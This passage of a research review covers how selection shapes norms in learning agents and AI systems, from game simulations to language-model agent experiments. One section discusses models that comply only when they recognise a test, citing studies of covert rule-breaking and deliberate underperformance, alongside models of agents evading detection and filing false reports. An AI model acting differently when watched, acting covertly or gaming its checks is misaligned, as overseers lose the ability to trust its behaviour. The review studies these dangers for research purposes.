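| 1.0 | 125 | 0.57 |

At the main setting, more than four in five populations died out. If agents that kept eating through a shortage wiped out their own populations, restraint would appear more common in the surviving populations than individual selection alone had made it. This would be a kind of selection among groups, even though the groups never compete. The claim that punishment prevents collapse has a similar weakness, because it rests on a subset of runs in which agents evolved to punish heavily and conserve energy.

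The populations that survived under punishment also settled on different amounts of eating, while competing populations all moved towards the maximum. This agrees with Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilize many rules, although chance alone would produce some variation among such small populations.

Anagnou and colleagues then artificially raised every agent's mood, and on average the agents ate more. They suggest that agents could therefore come to restrain each other with signals that lower mood, the equivalent of shouting, instead of physically damaging punishment. No such signals evolved in the simulation, and Anagnou and colleagues point out that agents might evolve to ignore them or use them to scare others away from food.

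### Fixed morals in a mixed population

Neither experiment put agents with very different moral rewards into direct competition. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, did so, but without an outer loop. Their 16 agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 over 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw what the others had done last and chose a partner. The agents came in nine types, which learned from different rewards:

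| Type | Learns from | Antisocial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | None |
| Utilitarian | The total payoff of both players | The same total, made negative |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player that cooperated last time | +5 for doing so |
| Equality | How close the two payoffs are | How far apart they are |
| Kindness | +5 for cooperating | +5 for defecting |

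Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type, so the setup is almost a test of evolutionary stability. If reward functions were copied according to game payoff, the selfish and antisocial types would generally gain and the prosocial types would lose. The deontological type, which earned the least, would probably disappear first.

A population with a deontological majority would be especially easy to invade. Deontological agents quickly learned to cooperate almost all the time, but they chose partners that always defected. An agent that never plays with a cooperator can't break a rule against exploiting cooperators. With a cooperative partner, it would always risk breaking the rule by accident, because all agents made random moves 5 per cent of the time. In a game with a defector, the deontological agent got 0 and its partner got 4, while two deontological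 agents would have got 3 each.

Frank expected people with a conscience to prosper if they could find each other. These agents could find each other, but they learned only from the moral reward, which gave them no incentive to do so. In the norm-utility function, this corresponds to η = 1.

A weighted reward would probably change this. Suppose the agent gives weight 1 − η to its payoff and η to the penalty of 5. It then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when 3(1 − η) > 4(1 − η) − 5η, which means η > 1/6. It defects against a defector, because doing so carries no penalty. When choosing partners, it gets about 3(1 − η) − 0.125η from a cooperator, where 0.125 is the average penalty for accidental defections, and 1 − η from a defector, so it chooses cooperators as long as η is below about 0.94. Between those limits, the same moral rule produces an agent that seeks out other cooperators and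 avoids being exploited. Tennant and colleagues plan to study rewards that combine moral and selfish motives.

The payoffs only roughly indicate which types selection would favor. They include the early episodes, when agents were still learning, and copying successful types would change the population in which the others learn. As their victims became scarce, the exploiters would more often play each other and get 1 per game.

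Comparing whole populations can give the opposite ranking. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) describes simulations in which all 100 agents in a population learned from the same kind of reward. Selfish populations had the highest death rate, because their members neither rescued each other nor shared spare food.

### Evolving the weight on a norm

None of these experiments lets η evolve in agents that also learn, though two studies from 2025 come close. According to Anagnou and colleagues, a model of guilt by Theodor Cimpeanu, Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han specifies in advance how guilt works, and evolution only determines whether agents have it. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) combines short-run learning with long-run evolution, but the evolving trait is how noisily agents learn, not what they find rewarding.

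Tennant and colleagues' game would need only small changes. The agents could learn from the weighted reward, start with η near zero, and leave copies in proportion to their game payoffs. The first agent with a weight above 1/6 would meet only defectors and earn about 1, like everyone else. Two such agents could recognize each other once both had cooperated, perhaps by accident, and would then earn 3 each. But partners can see only an agent's last move, so a selfish agent could cooperate once to attract a partner and then defect.

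## Theories of selection on the preferences of AI systems, 2023 to 2026

In the simulations of learning agents, a program determined which agents were copied, whereas commercial AI systems spread because people subscribe to them, build products on them and train new models from them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is enough for natural selection, which needs only agents that differ, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and variants that spread at different rates. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, likewise describe people as selecting among models when they give feedback in training and when they choose one product over another. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that some current systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting.

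How far the human theory carries over depends on how well its parts match these facts:

| Element of the human models | Counterpart for AI | Shown by a source, or analogy? |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Copied parameters, fine-tuning of an earlier model, reused prompts | Müller and colleagues report copying; that a preference passes on intact is an analogy |
| Fitness | Adoption and retention by users and developers | Han and colleagues describe people choosing among models; that a model's preferences decide the choice is an analogy |
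| Sanctions | Retraining, blocking, lost customers | Han and colleagues describe training on human feedback; the rest is an analogy |
| Observability | Testing and inspection | Müller and colleagues discuss testing, which reveals behaviour; reading preferences by inspection is an analogy |
| Competition between groups | Competition between firms and platforms | Han and colleagues describe rivalry between developers; treating firms as groups of evolving agents is an analogy |

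AI agents differ most from humans in what determines their fitness. A villager who eats on a fast day keeps the food, but when an AI agent breaks a rule, the gain usually goes to its user. The agent spreads only if that gain brings it more users. Users may therefore favour an agent that cheats third parties for them and, if they notice, drop one that cheats them.

Retraining changes what an AI system is disposed to do, so it is closer to upbringing than to a fine, which leaves a person's preferences as they were. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing the work of Müller and colleagues, points out that AI systems can pass on acquired traits and can improve by design rather than by random mutation. A developer who wants a higher η can train for it directly.

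### Strict rules and loose ones

Hendrycks imagines one company whose agent must never break the law and another whose agent must only avoid getting caught. He expects the second agent to do better because it has all of the first agent's options and a few more.

Suppose that breaking a rule is worth 1 to a company and that detection takes away 3. The chance of detection varies from case to case, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The loosely constrained agent breaks the rule when the chance is below a third and gains an average of 1/6 per opportunity, while the strict agent gains nothing.

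This calculation assumes that the loose agent judges the risk correctly. If it estimates every risk at half its true size, it breaks the rule whenever the true risk is below two thirds, and its losses equal its gains. If it underestimates the risk by more than half, the strict agent does better. The calculation also assumes that customers and business partners treat the two agents alike.

Hendrycks argues that selection favours selfishness, which he defines as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He expects competing companies to hand over more decisions to such agents and copy the most successful designs, and he expects new generations of AI to follow each other much faster than human generations do. He also notes that a product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful.

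The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that people choose which AI systems to reproduce, and can choose them for docility, obedience and lack of aggression. By docility they mean tameness, not Herbert Simon's readiness to learn from others. Even a ruthless market might then fail to favour selfish systems. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI that reproduces without human supervision. Boudry returned to the argument in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

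Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection comes from the open environment. Boudry thinks they overstate how close the ecosystem scenario is. They reply that breeding can also go wrong, because people can test a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests easily miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails on average 3 times in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but it would fail about 3,000 times over a million tasks.

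In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but too vague for regulators, who would need a measurable way to decide when a deployment is evolvable enough to require controls.

Hendrycks and his critics disagree largely about how well buyers and developers can discipline AI systems that they only partly understand. Their arguments are informal, but economists have modelled the problem.

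### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine runs a fixed program, described by a number h, that puts the first h units of output into copies of the machine and the rest into goods for people. Production uses up the machine, so one with h = 1 exactly replaces itself. Competing firms take prices as given and decide only how much electricity each machine gets. The total supply of electricity never changes.

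Suppose a machine on normal power produces 3 units. With h = 1, it makes one copy and 2 units of goods. Competition drives profits to zero, so its electricity also costs 2. A rogue machine with h = 1.5 makes 1.5 copies and only 1.5 units of goods.

If buyers can read each program, they can refuse to pay for copies of the rogue. If they do, a firm that runs the rogue on normal power sells goods for 1.5, pays 2 for electricity and loses 0.5. It therefore cuts the power, so the rogue makes at most one copy and can't spread. Transparency alone doesn't guarantee this, because buyers must also pay less for the rogue's copies than for other machines. If the copies sold for 1, like any other machine, the firm would break even and have no reason to cut the power.

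If buyers know nothing about the programs, every machine gets the same price and power. Rogue machines then multiply by 1.5 each generation, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. Starting at 1 in 1,000, rogues would make up half of all machines after about 17 generations if prices didn't change. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing.

Ely and Szentes care most about the case in between. Buyers see a noisy signal, equal to the number of copies a machine made plus an error between −a and a. Ordinary machines make one copy, so a signal above 1 + a exposes a rogue. The worst thing that could happen to the rogue is that buyers destroy all the copies it makes whenever this happens. Even then, a rogue multiplies by at least

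h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(z) is the probability that the error is below z. The first factor is the number of copies, and the second is the chance that the signal looks normal. At h = 1 the product is exactly 1. As h rises above 1, the number of copies grows at once, but the chance of exposure hardly grows at first, because Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density of errors, which makes errors close to the limit a extremely rare. Some rogue with h slightly above 1 therefore always spreads, however small a is.

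For example, suppose the errors lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards both ends:

| Extra copies the rogue makes | Chance of exposure | Minimum growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | × 1.005 |
| 2% | 2% | × 0.9996 |
| 5% | 12.5% | × 0.92 |

Buyers who destroy every copy exposed as rogue can keep out AI systems with no restraint, but not those with slightly less restraint than the rest.

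The theorem does not specify how quickly rogues spread. In this example, the best-hidden rogue takes about 140 generations to double its share. With a signal ten times as precise and equally harsh buyers, the rogue would take about 14,000. Better monitoring never makes the efficient economy stable in the model, but it could delay the problem for a very long time.

The distribution of the errors also matters. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a rogue that made 1 per cent more copies would face a 5 per cent chance of exposure. If buyers destroyed every exposed copy, the rogue's numbers would change by a factor of 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so buyers could eliminate it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the density of equally likely errors isn't continuous, as the theorem assumes, but it shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

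Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a comment on an earlier draft, suggests that rising costs might stop the machines from multiplying. The model's fixed supply of electricity already limits their number, since each additional machine gets less power, but consumption is zero at that limit. The comment also proposes contracts that would reward machines for serving people. These could influence a system that responds to rewards, but a machine in this model follows its fixed program whatever buyers offer.

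The model probably applies better to AI that runs factories or trains other AI than to chatbots, whose numbers depend on their customers. The model also has no norm-utility function. In it, restraint reduces the number of copies a machine makes, much as internalization lowers a person's payoff, but does not lead others to treat the machine better.

### A constraint that other people can see

When people deal with each other through AI agents, a visible restraint on one side's agent can change how the other side behaves. Ao and Wu study a prisoner's dilemma in which each player first chooses an AI to act for her. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves the choice to its user. Before acting, players see each other's AI but not each other's preferences.

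The population has selfish people, who never choose the moral AI, and conditional cooperators, who get a bonus from mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a bonus of 3, the threshold for cooperating without AI is one half, the same as for internalizers with guilt of 3. If conditional cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population, then without AI everyone defects and earns 1.

The moral AI gives a cooperator a way to be credible. If she meets another cooperator who has an unconstrained AI, he sees that she will cooperate and does the same. This raises her utility from 1 to 3 + 3 = 6, a gain of 5. If she meets a selfish person, he exploits her and she loses 1. Against someone who also has a moral AI, her own choice of AI makes no difference. If cooperators make up a share x and a fraction m of them have adopted the moral AI,

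utility gain from adopting = 5x(1 − m) − (1 − x).

When nobody has adopted it yet, this is positive if x is above 1/6. As more cooperators adopt it, fewer remain whose behaviour an adopter could change, so adoption stops when the gain reaches zero. At x = 0.4, this happens when 70 per cent of cooperators have adopted the moral AI. Average material payoffs are then:

| Person | Share of population | Material payoff |
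|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a moral AI | 28% | 1.20 |
| Cooperator with an unconstrained AI | 12% | 1.56 |
| Selfish person | 60% | 2.12 |

In Ao and Wu's model, everyone earns more than they would without AI, but selfish people gain the most because they exploit people who have given up the option to defect. Selection therefore reduces the share of cooperators. Demand for the moral AI falls with that share and disappears when cooperators make up only a sixth of the population, so Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating.

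Hendrycks expects constrained systems to lose because constraints remove useful options. Here, people want the system because it is constrained, and it loses because their preferences evolve in response to its success. The AI needs no preferences of its own, and it becomes more or less common only as people adopt or abandon it.

Ao and Wu also vary how visible and how reliable the moral AI is. If players see the other side's AI only 80 per cent of the time, the moral AI is less useful, and demand for it disappears earlier, when the share of cooperators falls to about 21 per cent instead of 17. If the AI's constraint fails 10 per cent of the time and leaves its user free to choose, demand lasts until the share falls to about 15.5 per cent, because the constraint is still credible and users can occasionally defend themselves or defect.

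Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI makes a larger difference. There is then an equilibrium in which everybody adopts the moral AI and earns 3, and selection against cooperators stops. Selfish people comply in this equilibrium only because nobody would deal with them otherwise. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model doesn't determine which one a population reaches.

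The argument's weakest point is its timescale, because demand for moral AI falls only after material payoffs have changed what people want, through imitation or descent. AI products change within months, so developers may have replaced the technology long before it could reduce demand for itself.

### What people delegate

Ao and Wu's users choose between two ready-made options, but people can also program their agents or give them goals. Han and colleagues review experiments in which delegating to an agent worked as a commitment. People bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. In a collective-risk game, where members of a group may lose their money if they don't reach a shared target, groups did much better when members chose or programmed an agent in advance. An agent that follows its instructions will continue to do so after a bad first round, when a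 person might give up in anger.

An evolutionary model of this game offers a tentative explanation by separating the mistakes people make when playing from those they make when programming an agent. When players in the model could delegate or play for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent earned the highest payoff in the long run. But the human participants had very unequal earnings, and most said they would rather play themselves. Selection by payoff could therefore favor ready-made agents while selection by adoption disfavors them.

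Agents that always cooperate also risk being exploited. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people and were keen to exploit them. In an evolutionary model with the same pattern, players became less cooperative once they saw the artificial agents as cooperative enough. In other models, a few agents that always cooperate can stabilize cooperation, though the result depends on how strongly selection favours higher payoffs. The alternative is a discriminating agent, which cooperates only with cooperative partners and so resembles the internalizer who felt guilty only about exploiting cooperators.

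Users may also want agents that break norms. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, people asked for more dishonesty when they could set a broad goal than when they had to specify each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions more readily than human delegates did. If this holds for paying customers, adoption would favour agents that internalize obedience to the user over agents that internalize honesty towards everyone else.

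Lost customers and regulation might work against this. But Han and colleagues note that models of competition between AI developers mostly focus on races with a single winner and leave out users' trust. They would like future models to answer, among other questions, whether scandals change developers' incentives.

### Sanctions depend on what others observe

In these models, people react to what an agent does, or to a visible constraint on what it can do. Han and colleagues point out that different internal processes can produce identical outputs, and that a model that counts only outputs will not capture the difference. This matters most for internalization, because an agent that values a norm and an agent that fears retraining behave identically whenever they expect someone to check.

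Suppose a developer checks a share k of an agent's tasks. An internalizer always follows the rule. An instrumental complier follows it only when it recognizes a check, and it fails to recognize a fraction q of them. Breaking the rule on an unchecked task adds g to its fitness, perhaps because it finishes faster and its user doesn't notice the shortcut. Failing a check takes away L, and working out whether a task is a check takes away d. The internalizer does better when

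qkL + d > (1 − k)g.

If the developer checks 5 per cent of tasks, g is 0.1, the penalty L is 20 and d is zero, the internalizer does better than the instrumental complier when the complier fails to recognize more than 9.5 per cent of the checks. If the complier recognizes every check, q is zero and L has no effect, so raising it from 20 to 200 would make no difference. Selection would then favour the complier for any positive g, even though both agents had perfect records.

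Penalties can therefore favour internalization only when agents misjudge whether they are being watched. This includes cases where nobody checks an act at the time but its consequences come to light later. For example, a shortcut in a program may cause a failure months afterwards. If the user traces the failure to the agent, the original task was in effect a check that the agent didn't recognize.

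The effort of calculation (d) could also favour internalizers, a possibility Lozano and colleagues allowed for in their fitness function. This effort may be small for a language model, because the text it has to read anyway often contains signs of a test.

Evidence on q comes from studies of whether models recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

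The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. For example, if a model recognized 80 per cent of tests, and acted covertly in 0.1 per cent of those and 1.6 per cent of the others, its measured rate would be 0.4 per cent. Its rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, would be 1.6 per cent, four times as high.

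Anthropic described a related experiment in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025. Researchers suppressed the model's internal activity patterns associated with recognizing a test, and in some cases misaligned behaviour became more common. This is better evidence than written reasoning, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it does.

Neither result shows that a model complies to avoid retraining. A test may remind it of the rules, just as people may follow a rule more carefully right after an experimenter reads it to them. Both studies also concern individual models rather than populations under selection. They do show that q can be well below 1 in current systems, which weakens the incentive sanctions could provide for internalization.

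Inspection could avoid the problem if it let developers select models for their values rather than for how they behave when observed. It would then serve the same function as blushing in Frank's model. But if developers keep retraining or discarding models until one passes inspection, they also favour models whose faults the inspection can't detect. Ely and Szentes's buyers do the same when they destroy every machine with a suspicious signal and leave the slightly rogue ones to multiply. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some inspection methods out of training and using them only to decide whether to release a model, although each rejection still selects slightly for faults those methods can't detect.

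## Selection experiments with language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

A language-model agent usually combines a general model with a prompt, which describes its task and how to approach it. Researchers can copy an agent by copying its prompt and produce variation by asking a model to rewrite the prompt. Since 2024, several teams have run small evolutionary experiments this way, and some saw cooperation spread. But cooperation can spread in such experiments without being selected for, and agents can cooperate without valuing cooperation.

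### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes one of the first experiments, a donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in new pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair can give away some of its units, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can benefit only if later partners reward its giving. Each donor sees what its partner gave last time, along with up to two earlier donations in the chain. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, they finish with an average of 30,720.

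The six agents with the most units then survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for 10 generations, five times with each of three models.

Average resources rose across generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in only three of its five runs. Resources showed little lasting change with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. In those three Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one.

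In another version, donors could also spend units to take away twice as many from their partner. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer but punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, so punishment itself can hardly explain their gain. The threat of punishment might explain it, or the difference could be due to chance.

The instructions told agents to maximize their units and warned that only the best half would survive. Their generosity therefore looks more like an attempt to benefit from a good reputation than like an internalized norm.

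### Selection or rewriting?

New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes point out that this could explain the difference between the models. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will rise even when selection doesn't favour it. New agents make up half the population, so if they give 10 percentage points more than the survivors on average, each generation's average giving will be 5 points above the survivors' average.

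The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects. If *z* is an agent's compliance with a norm and *w* is its fitness, scaled to average 1, then

change in mean compliance = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term, the covariance between fitness and compliance, measures selection. It is negative when compliers leave fewer copies. The second term measures transmission. It averages Δz, the difference between an agent's compliance and that of its copies, over all agents, giving more weight to agents with more copies.

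Take four agents:

| Agent | Compliance z | Fitness w | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.465 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.465 − 0.5 = −0.035. With perfect copying, mean compliance would fall from 0.5 to 0.465. But if every rewriting adds 0.10, the transmission term is 0.10 and mean compliance rises by 0.065. Selection still works against the norm in this case, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that selection favoured it.

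If rewriting added 0.035 instead, the two effects would cancel and the average would stay the same. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats such balances between selection and biased transmission as a general feature of evolution.

The remedy is to run a second population in which survival is random. Every agent there has the same expected fitness, so the selection term is zero on average, and mean compliance rises by 0.10 from rewriting alone. Subtracting this from the 0.065 leaves the selection term, −0.035. The subtraction is exact only if rewriting changes every prompt by the same amount. This may not hold over many generations, because the two populations will have different prompts and a model may rewrite a strict prompt differently from a lax one.

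Another solution is to avoid rewriting. Willis and colleagues asked models to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, turned these into Python programs and let the programs compete in simulated populations, where each copy acts just like its parent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that cooperative strategies prevailed under most conditions. But selection could act only on programs the models had written, so the result still partly reflects what those models tend to write.

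### A market with a neutral condition

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a population with random survival, which the donor game lacked. Its 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to subtract one product of five-digit numbers from another.

In both markets, agents began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it. The neutral condition had no money, and each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

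An agent in the first market breaks even if it is right 80 per cent of the time, because it then loses an average of 100 a round in fines. At the start, agents were right 37 per cent of the time. An agent that stayed at this level would lose 215 a round and go bankrupt in about five rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
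|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, about half as much as in the market with fines. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues accept that rewriting may favour longer and more careful work. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. They therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection and leave the cause of the change in token use open. Agents were also replaced more than twice as often in the neutral condition as in the market with fines, so the neutral results probably overstate how much rewriting contributed in that market.

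The agents never learned how the market worked and received no feedback, so avoiding fines couldn't have been their reason for being accurate. Selection acted on their prompts. Some successful prompts made accuracy a priority, with lines such as "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed". This resembles an internalized rule because it doesn't mention any reward. But nobody tested whether these agents would stay accurate if they knew that carelessness was profitable. Getting sums right also isn't a norm that agents enforce on one another.

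The token market never penalized accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Following a norm can also take extra text, for example when an agent asks permission or checks whom an action would harm, so a market that charges for tokens could select against the norm even if nobody wanted to weaken it.

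### Traits that hitchhike in training

Developers also change agents by training the model itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation also applies to this training. The population is the model's possible responses, and a response's fitness is the factor by which a training step changes its probability. A flattering response remains flattering however likely it becomes, so for traits of this kind the transmission term is zero, and the covariance between trait and fitness accounts for the whole change in the trait's average.

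One experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that was right in a fixed share of cases, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The covariance, summed over 100 training steps, closely matched the measured change.

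A model that can't do the sums is right a quarter of the time if it guesses among four options, but half the time if it follows hints that are right half the time. Training therefore reinforces deference to hints, although the reward does not explicitly include it. Similarly, in Gintis's model, a norm that lowers its holders' fitness spreads along with a beneficial one. This effect can strengthen or weaken a norm, depending on whether the responses that earn reward also tend to follow it.

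### Punishers written into the prompt

Punishment is central to most models of human norms, but the experiments so far had little or none. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) recreated Boyd and Richerson's punishment model with eight agents that used Llama 3 70B. The agents ate together in groups of four and split the bill, so ordering the expensive meal shifted part of its price onto the others.

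Each prompt assigned one of four strategies. Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and order the cheap one from then on. The other three always order the cheap meal. Easy-going cooperators never punish, cooperator-punishers punish those who order the expensive meal, and moralists also punish anyone who fails to punish.

After each meal, a coded rule compared an agent with a randomly chosen other. The agent adopted the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the other's lead in payoff. With a lead of 1 the chance is 73 per cent, and with no lead it is 50 per cent. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals, one for each combination of starting mix and punishment:

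| Loss from being punished, relative to the punisher's loss | Two reluctant cooperators at the start | Three reluctant cooperators at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators dominate |
| 3 to 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 6 to 1 | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

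Strong punishment removed the reluctant cooperators in all four simulations that specified it, as in Boyd and Richerson's model. Chance probably determined which kind of punisher remained, since both kinds earn the same once everyone cooperates, and a 50 per cent chance of switching can easily leave only one kind among eight agents. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call their results preliminary.

The strategies passed between agents unchanged, so rewriting can't explain the outcome. But the agents' choices matched their assigned strategies every time. A moralist cooperated because its prompt said that moralists always cooperate, so the simulation can show which instructions spread but not whether an agent came to value what it was doing.

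### False reports

A norm can also fail because agents misuse the sanctions. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules, and a report could remove the accused from the simulation. The agents, all instructed to follow the rules, competed for attention on social media, for chatbot users, or for fish in a shared lake.

Ye and Steinhardt trained one version of the model Qwen3-Next on bad advice and insecure code and another on good advice and secure code, then ran half the agents on each. Neither kind of training concerned social media, chatbots or fishing, but agents using the first version broke more rules and, in the social-media and chatbot settings, filed many more false reports. Both groups faced the same sanctions, so the difference came from dispositions the models acquired in training. This is some evidence that language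 models can differ in how much weight they give a rule, though Ye and Steinhardt measured behaviour only while enforcement was in place.

In the fishing setting, the badly trained agents mostly reported real offenders. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so accurate reports served their interests. This resembles the self-interested punishment in Krasnow and colleagues' model. In the social media setting, however, an agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the rules.

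Ye and Steinhardt compared several ways of handling reports. The table shows each mechanism's score for the badly trained agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism separates offenders from compliant agents no better than random removal would, and higher scores are better.

| What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
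| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same, and a false reporter is out | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The last mechanism computes reputation as

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of valid reports, f the number of false ones, and k sets the severity. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, an agent with five valid and five false reports falls to 7/53, or about 0.13. If each false report counted the same as a valid one, it would have 7/13, or about 0.54, and could go on mixing honest reports with malicious ones.

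These scores correspond roughly to the selection term in the Price equation. Suppose half of all agents comply, a mechanism removes 40 per cent of offenders and 20 per cent of compliers, and copies of the survivors fill the gaps. The share of compliers rises from 50 to 57 per cent. If the mechanism removes 40 per cent of both groups, there is no selection for compliance, and if the score is below 1, selection favours offenders. Ye and Steinhardt didn't replace the agents they removed, so they measured selection without inheritance.

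### Norms that change without selection

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied societies of agents that make their own norms. The agents share a lake and choose how hard to fish. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, see how well some of their peers are doing, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. Nobody tells them how their choices affect payoffs. A society fails when the fish stock collapses or the first agent starves.

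The researchers tested seven models with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. Agents began with altruistic norms (such as preserving the lake for future generations), selfish norms, or a mixture. When fish grew back quickly, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival and the starting norms only 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 societies often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies usually lasted about 30. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation because some altruistic societies caught too little and starved.

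Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Societies with neither voting nor social learning lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only social learning 17.6, and those with only voting 27.1. The average over all conditions was 21.0, which implies about 23 for the full design. Voting alone worked best on average, perhaps because agents who watch their peers may imitate one who is briefly doing well by overfishing.

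Gupta and colleagues describe social learning as an evolutionary mechanism, but their language-model agents never copied each other's strategies. No agent left copies of itself, and each run ended when the first agent died. The selection term was therefore zero within each run, and all changes in norms came from agents revising their own views.

Gupta and colleagues also call an agent's personal norm its internalized view of what is right. An agent that held such a view would keep to it after punishment ended. In a preliminary simulation, they switched off punishment at round 15 and cooperation declined faster, but those agents followed simple numerical rules. The researchers did not repeat this test with language models.

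### Conformity or internalization?

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that behaviour alone can't show why agents cooperate. They had 12 agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 10 tokens a round, and every token it contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing one token lowered its own payoff by 0.6. After each round, the researchers privately asked agents what contribution was typical (roughly the descriptive norm) and what contribution was socially acceptable (roughly the injunctive norm). They tested four small models, with ten runs per condition.

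Asking these questions raised contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. Agents also moved towards their stated norms. If an agent contributed 5 and said that 8 was right, it contributed about 0.6 more in the next round, other things equal. The stated injunctive norm had a slightly larger effect than the descriptive one, although its effect was close to zero for GPT-4o mini.

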